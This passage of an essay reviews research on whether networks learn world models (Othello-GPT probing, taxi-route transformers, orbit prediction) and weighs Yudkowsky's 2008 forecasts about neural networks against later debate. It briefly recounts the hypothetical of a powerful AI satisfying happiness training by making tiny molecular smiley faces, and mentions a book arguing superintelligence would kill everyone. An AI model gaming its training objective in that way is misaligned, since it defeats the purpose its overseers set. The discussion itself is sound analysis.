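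The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can see completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In tests on an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also found that they could extract a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

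This model contains less about causes than the 2024 theorem requires. For example, an agent may know that pulling a lever starts both a lamp and a fan without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan or the other way round. It can still achieve any goal that involves the lever. Which circuit powers the other matters only if someone later cuts one of them.

Both proofs show only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. They don't show how a network stores its model, or even that it uses one, so researchers still had to look inside actual networks.

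### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "C5", with no description of the rules, the colours or the shape of the board.

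After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this result. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time in tests that included those games.

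They then trained a second, much smaller network to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. It misread about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board, compared with 26% for an untrained network. A weighted sum of the internal numbers did badly at telling black discs from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a weighted sum works well if it instead distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's.

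Reading a board out of a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Li and colleagues intervened. They adjusted Othello-GPT's internal numbers until the board read out of them showed one disc changed, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a real game, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

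This intervention applies Pearl's *do* to the network itself and shows that the internal board causes the predictions. It is stronger evidence than researchers had for the Bayesian beliefs inside a transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and every position follows exactly from the moves.

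### Directions from a bad map

Manhattan is a harder case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained transformers to predict each turn. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

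All three networks gave a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced the taxi off its chosen route, always leaving it a way to the destination:

| Network trained on | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
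| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The figures are the share of trips with a valid route. A detour at one turn in a hundred would hardly affect a driver with a good map.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same corner alike. A taxi's legal routes from a corner to a given destination don't depend on how it reached the corner. The network trained on random wandering passed this test only half the time, and the others at most a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the third network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that all three networks were very far from recovering the real map.

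That conclusion was too strong for the third network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside it and could reliably identify the taxi's current position for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the taxi's position as represented inside the network to a corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from that corner, which it never did without the change.

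So the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long trips, far from the destination, the pattern for the true position gets weaker, so the network can mistake another intersection for its own. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the pattern for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The same change raised success in their version of the detour test only from 63% to 72%, so the network must have had other problems too.

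The same methods found little evidence of a map in the network trained on shortest routes, and could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues were right about that network. Its training data included no examples of what happens after a taxi takes a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random moves resemble an experiment because they show the results of actions that a good player or driver would never choose. The networks trained on random moves also had more data, so randomness may not explain the whole difference. But the network trained on routes with traffic had 31 million examples and handled detours no better than the one with 2.9 million, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

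### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would go, but Newton's law of gravity explained why, and it also applied to situations that Kepler's ellipses didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would likewise get from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

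The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers used answers from a program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

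This test was probably too hard in one respect, because a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. As with the chocolate statistics, the network had little chance of working out the answer from the data. But it also did badly on our own solar system, where it had seen examples of the correct forces and mostly needed to learn how they change with distance. It seems to have learned ways of continuing orbits that were of little use for anything else.

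Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason for this when they trained Othello networks to draw the board. The networks often drew the wrong board, but it usually allowed the same next moves as the right one, which is all that predicting moves requires. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, which stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. They think this helps because a taxi that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn.

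### Needed by the machine, but not from its builder

In 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson that the builders of an AI couldn't leave out causal graphs. He seems to have been right that a capable machine needs causal knowledge. The theorems show that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes must contain a good deal of causal information, whatever its design. But he seems to have been wrong that the builders have to supply it. Nobody gave Othello-GPT a board or the taxi network a street map, and each learned a representation of one because it helped to predict the next move.

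How much causal structure a network learns depends on its training. Networks learned much more from random moves than from expert ones, and a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly learned almost nothing about gravity. Language models learn from a mixture of data, since people write about experiments and mistakes as well as successes, and many models now also learn by acting. The experiments described here used small networks built for one task, or language models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how much causal structure the models of 2026 have learned.

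They do show that good performance is poor evidence of it. All three taxi networks gave almost perfect directions until someone blocked the road.

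## What the essays predicted, and how readers have judged them

Yudkowsky made very few predictions in these posts, and the boldest was about symbolic AI. Many readers remember him predicting that neural networks would fail because he mocked enthusiasm for them so thoroughly.

### Forecasts and attitudes

Yudkowsky had started a year earlier, in October 2007, with "The Outside the Box Box". He wrote that people who tell others to think outside the box usually also point out where "outside the box" is. In his example, people outside the AI field who want a revolutionary idea all retrieve the same one from memory, neural networks that work just like the human brain. He called this a cached thought and complained that it had been around for three decades with "still no general intelligence".

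That last remark is hard to reconcile with his own advice in the essay to look for good ideas instead of new ones. An unoriginal idea about AI could be right, just as two and two make four even though everyone agrees that they do. One commenter pointed out that people were using neural networks with great success in many fields, and that the networks' lack of general intelligence did not count against them.

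By November 2008, Yudkowsky was more careful. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he again wrote that neural networks had been "failing" for thirty years, but he explained that he meant "not yet succeeding" and declined to draw any conclusion from it. His remarks on what would or wouldn't work are of several kinds:

| What he wrote | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| Three decades of neural networks and "Still no general intelligence" | Mockery, with a hint that the record counts against them |
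| Thirty years of "failing" doesn't license any particular conclusion | A refusal to forecast |
| "I'm no fan of neurons" | An attitude |
| "Emphatically not", on using neural networks | A choice about his own work |
| Someone builds a network because the brain is one, "And nothing happens. Why should it?" | A rejected argument |
| GOFAI wouldn't work even on a computer "the size of the moon" | A forecast about symbolic AI |
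| A neural network that works "will turn out to have Bayesian structure" | A forecast about why networks work, if they do |

The forecast about symbolic AI has held up so far, though it assumed a computer the size of the moon and so has not been tested directly. The line in "Failure By Analogy" about nothing happening comes closest to a forecast against neural networks. Its literal point is only that people need a better reason to expect success, but few readers would have finished the essay expecting networks to succeed.

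The forecast about Bayesian structure comes from another post of 2008, in which Yudkowsky explained that one kind of neural network is mathematically the same as a simple Bayesian method called naive Bayes. Suppose one email in five is spam, so the odds are 1 to 4, and the word "prize" is eight times as common in spam as in other email. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 8, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. A smooth unit of the 1986 kind can do the same calculation with logarithms. It needs a bias of log(1/4) = −1.386 and a weight of log 8 = 2.079 for "prize". When the word appears, the total input is 0.693, and

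1 / (1 + e^(−0.693)) = 0.67

Each further word adds its own weight, as long as the words are independent clues and missing words add nothing. Yudkowsky guessed that smooth units worked well partly because they "sneak in a little Bayesian reasoning while the designers aren't looking". The 2012 ImageNet network weakened this explanation for hidden units, since it did better with units that don't have this curve. But the post shows that months before the essays on AI design, he knew neural networks could work and had a mathematical idea of why.

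### Marketing, safety or timing?

In 2023, readers on LessWrong argued about how to judge the essays. One critic collected quotations from Yudkowsky and asked whether someone who expected the modern revolution in neural networks could plausibly have written them. He thought that Yudkowsky had mocked people who were excited about neural networks, that the networks had then done extremely well, and that the obvious conclusion was "Eliezer was wrong".

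Michael Tontchev replied that Yudkowsky had criticised the advertising of neural networks, not the networks themselves. That is true of most of "The Outside the Box Box" and of the lemon glazing argument, but it doesn't explain the remark "I'm no fan of neurons". A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky was replying to the comment signed "Marvin Minsky", when neural networks were very different from today's. But Yudkowsky had added that his view might be "clearer from other posts", so he wasn't only responding to that comment.

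The defender also mentioned the running robot with about twenty neurons, which Yudkowsky had described with obvious excitement. The critic countered that Yudkowsky admired the robot because its builders understood every neuron, and that nobody understands a language model that way. The critic seems right, because Yudkowsky used the robot to mock the idea that networks have to be mysterious.

The defender's best argument was that "neural networks", as people used the phrase in 2007, hardly counted as a plan. Building a program such as AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, still required finding the right kind of network and buying computers fast enough to train it. The defender compared this with "model-based reinforcement learning", which everybody knew for years was the next step, although nobody could write down a version that performed well. Yudkowsky had made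 the same complaint in his example of wagons made of nonwood. But the ImageNet winners of 2012 relied largely on methods from the 1980s, so the old idea was closer to a plan than the defender implied. The defender eventually agreed that the episode was evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what would work.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had argued early on that bigger networks would keep improving, defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He said Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and had mainly objected that nobody could make such black boxes safe enough to trust with great power. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky was wrong only about how soon the networks would succeed.

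The part about safety fits the 2008 book chapter in which Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque, but it fits the blog essays less well. In "Failure By Analogy", he asks why a network should become intelligent at all, and in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" he calls networks easier to analyse than expert systems. He could only have been wrong about timing if he had expected neural networks to succeed eventually, and he didn't express that expectation in the essays.

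Another participant found no claim in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" that neural networks would fail, "other than on the level of vibes". This is accurate but only a partial defence, because Yudkowsky was also responsible for the essay's tone. A reader choosing a research career in 2008 would probably have noticed that tone more than one careful sentence about drawing no conclusions.

A similar argument in another thread shows how easily people credit Yudkowsky with forecasts. Jacob Cannell wrote that deep learning "did not fail in the way EY predicted". When someone asked for the prediction, Cannell said he meant an implicit one. They were discussing the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to have an AI learn what happiness is from human faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky had objected that a powerful AI might satisfy such training by making tiny molecular smiley faces. Cannell thought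 this objection underrated learning, since networks now model faces extremely well. But in 2008 Yudkowsky had also imagined the AI making "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face", so the objection didn't depend on the AI being bad at faces. Cannell answered that the sculptor in that example was a superintelligence, not the network that people had trained to recognise happiness.

### Could he have been hiding it?

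The defender in the first thread also suggested that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the success of neural networks, he might have kept quiet because he thought they would be hard to make safe. The critic replied that if Yudkowsky had wanted to hide this, it would have been easier to say nothing about neural networks than to mock them in public.

A rough calculation shows how much this reply weakens the suggestion. Suppose a reader initially sees a 5% chance that Yudkowsky secretly expected neural networks to succeed. The reader also thinks there is a 20% chance he would write several posts making fun of them if he did expect this, and a 60% chance if he didn't. Bayes' rule then lowers the 5% to 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6), or a little under 2%.

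The critic added that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction, a short code computed from the text that would have kept it secret but let him prove later what he had written. If a successful hashed prediction would have raised readers' opinion of him, probability theory requires that the lack of one lower it, but only slightly if people rarely publish such predictions. Suppose good forecasters publish them 4% of the time and poor ones 1% of the time, and a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be either. Finding one would raise the probability that he is a good forecaster from 50% to 80%, while not finding one would lower it only to about 49%.

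### What others expected at the time

Branwen also defended Yudkowsky by recalling how unimpressive neural networks were in 2008. He was interested in them himself, and remembered that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German researcher who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's networks, had little to show beyond success with handwritten digits. Branwen said that almost everyone was wrong about deep learning's prospects.

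Some researchers were already arguing for it, though. In 2007, Geoffrey Hinton gave a lecture at Google about networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. The network passes a picture of a digit through smaller and smaller layers, down to a few dozen units, then tries to reconstruct the picture from those units. This works only if the units capture the picture's important features. A second, ordinary network can then learn from a few labelled examples which digit the units represent. One participant in the 2023 thread remembered the lecture as the first big leap in the technology for decades.

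Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun made a broader case in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, also from 2007. They argued that the most popular learning methods of the time compared each new case with similar past ones, so they needed an impractical number of examples when what they were learning varied in many ways at once. A network with many layers can combine what it learns in one layer in many different ways in the next. Bengio and LeCun thought this ability was crucial for progress on the complex tasks that AI requires.

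They explain what kind of regularity deep networks can exploit, which is the kind of explanation Yudkowsky said he respected in statistical learning. Their argument doesn't depend on the brain, on rebellion against logic or on the failures of expert systems. He could have tested his doubts against it in 2008, but he doesn't mention it in the essays.

Schmidhuber had written in 2006 that methods for learning to process sequences, his laboratory's speciality, were progressing rapidly. He also speculated that the gaps between major historical events were shrinking and would approach zero within a few decades, though he wondered whether this only reflected how people remember the past.

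Others predicted dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in 1998 that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s, and he expected the software to keep pace with the hardware. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote at the end of 2009 that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. Branwen thinks Legg was the exception to the general error, but for partly wrong reasons. Legg relied on the growth of computing power, which turned out to matter enormously, and on discoveries about the brain, most of which later networks did not use.

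Yudkowsky's doubts were therefore normal for 2008, and reasonable for anyone judging only by what networks could do that year. It is fairer to criticize him for concentrating on the weakest arguments for neural networks when specialists had already published stronger ones.

### What he said later

In a 2010 discussion, Yudkowsky commented only on projects advertised as artificial general intelligence, which he said tended to come from people who wrongly thought they had solved the whole problem. He had a chance to say that the machine learning of the time couldn't lead to general intelligence, but did not.

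In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with search, had beaten a professional Go player. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before general AI. He wrote on Facebook that people often became alarmed too easily, and that neither Deep Blue's chess victory nor driverless cars had been such a sign. In 2017, he admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Thomas Kwa, another participant in the 2023 discussion, had heard from someone at Yudkowsky's institute that the match surprised Yudkowsky.

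One reader remembers Yudkowsky writing in a Facebook group between 2014 and 2017 that deep learning had changed his views somewhat, but that it was not the royal road to general intelligence. The reader also remembers, less clearly, that he leaned more towards symbolic AI. Nobody has produced the post. The remarks about deep learning are consistent with what he said later. A leaning towards symbolic AI is hard to reconcile with the computer the size of the moon, unless he was using "symbolic AI" loosely to mean anything other than deep learning, as some people do.

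Also in 2016, he told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that "AI is a software problem" and that nobody could predict its arrival from the growth of computing power. He didn't expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms from neuroscience, and compared them to the first aircraft, which didn't look like birds. The transformer owes little to neuroscience, which supports his claim about algorithms. His claim that AI is a software problem now looks too simple, because progress in AI turned out to depend heavily on computing power.

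Yudkowsky also repeated to Horgan that accurate beliefs require hidden Bayesian structure. But when Horgan asked about the theory that the brain is Bayesian, Yudkowsky compared the question to asking whether a Honda runs on a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of physics textbooks. Every car engine obeys the laws that the Carnot engine illustrates, but no car contains one. He guessed that the brain had a few parts that really were Bayesian and many that were improvised.

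Yudkowsky still had doubts about scale after GPT-3. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he said that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the views of people such as Dario Amodei, who had made "something like an advance prediction" about them. But he didn't believe that a straightforward extension of the same design would reach human-level performance, even with 300 trillion weights and ten trillion training samples. He had his own ideas about how to build general intelligence, which weren't "just scaling up Stack More Layers". He declined to describe them because he thought a correct theory of how to build such a machine would be dangerous to publish.

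This forecast is much clearer than anything Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in 2008, although nobody has tested it exactly. He thought that training with 10^16 operations per step for 10^13 steps, or 10^29 operations in total, would be insufficient. That is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers have also added other kinds of training, so the systems of 2026 aren't a straightforward extension of GPT-3. But they have improved greatly with far less computation than 10^29 operations.

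Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it became general, and Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind?" He didn't think he was supposed to know such things, except in rare cases. This supports readers who say the essays weren't forecasts of what networks could do. It also means he can't claim much credit for foreseeing how AI would develop.

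In a 2023 podcast with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and he said yes when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. He was admitting that he had underestimated how far transformers could go, which Branwen's explanation that he was wrong only about timing doesn't cover. He wasn't admitting an error in the 2008 essays, since transformers didn't exist then. In his 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

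By 2025, Yudkowsky was warning about trained neural networks. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as grown, not crafted, and argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, complained that Yudkowsky had never explained why arguments from an era of hand-written programs should apply to deep learning. An employee of his institute replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about which kind of design would succeed. The 2008 essays only partly fit that description, since he ruled out GOFAI completely and made clear that he disliked neural networks.

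In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three other critics of the book (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objected that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. Yudkowsky had once made the same complaint about neural networks. The critics run a company that develops AI, so they have a stake in the debate, but readers can check their complaint against the book.

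### His record as a forecaster

The best-known assessment of Yudkowsky's predictions is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022). Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other clever people who have thought about the subject for a long time. He called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

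At about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people. Neither happened, and he had largely stopped giving dates by the time he wrote the essays on AI design.

Garfinkel's third example is more relevant here, although he doesn't discuss the essays on neural networks. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team would have some deep insights, write an AI that could reprogram itself, and set off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel thinks this picture came from the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. People would improve the system by writing code, without needing much computing power.

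This expectation has proved much less accurate than the remarks about neural networks. Yudkowsky rejected both camps but still imagined progress as a programmer would, so he missed how much would depend on data and enormous computers. Hanson had stressed these, but he made mistakes too. He also praised Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense facts by hand for decades.

Ngo objected that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that many people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. He would still trust the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without having unusually reliable probabilities. Yudkowsky did, however, get the general direction wrong on neural networks.

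The AI researcher Quintin Pope used the essays more directly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), where he placed Yudkowsky among the "grizzled old cynics" who had doubted deep learning. Many of them doubted it because, in theory, a network with more weights than it needs should memorise its examples and fail on new ones. As evidence, Pope cited the passage about the brain from "Failure By Analogy", but he conceded in brackets that it dismisses an argument for neural networks and doesn't predict their failure.

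Pope also doubts Yudkowsky's sense of how hard research is. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, couldn't have worked on the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they did work on the first attempt, and that it took less than a day. By contrast, Yudkowsky had been surprised by how long researchers took to find backpropagation.

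Pope then argues that Yudkowsky should become more hopeful whenever he finds that he was wrong about AI. By analogy, if an outside critic predicts that a rocket will explode and turns out to be wrong about how rockets work, an explosion should seem less likely.

Yudkowsky thought that opaque methods would be very hard to make safe, but he also expected them to stall before they became dangerous. The second belief was a reason for hope, because it left time for someone to find a method that people could understand. That belief was mistaken, which makes the outlook worse for anyone who still holds the first.
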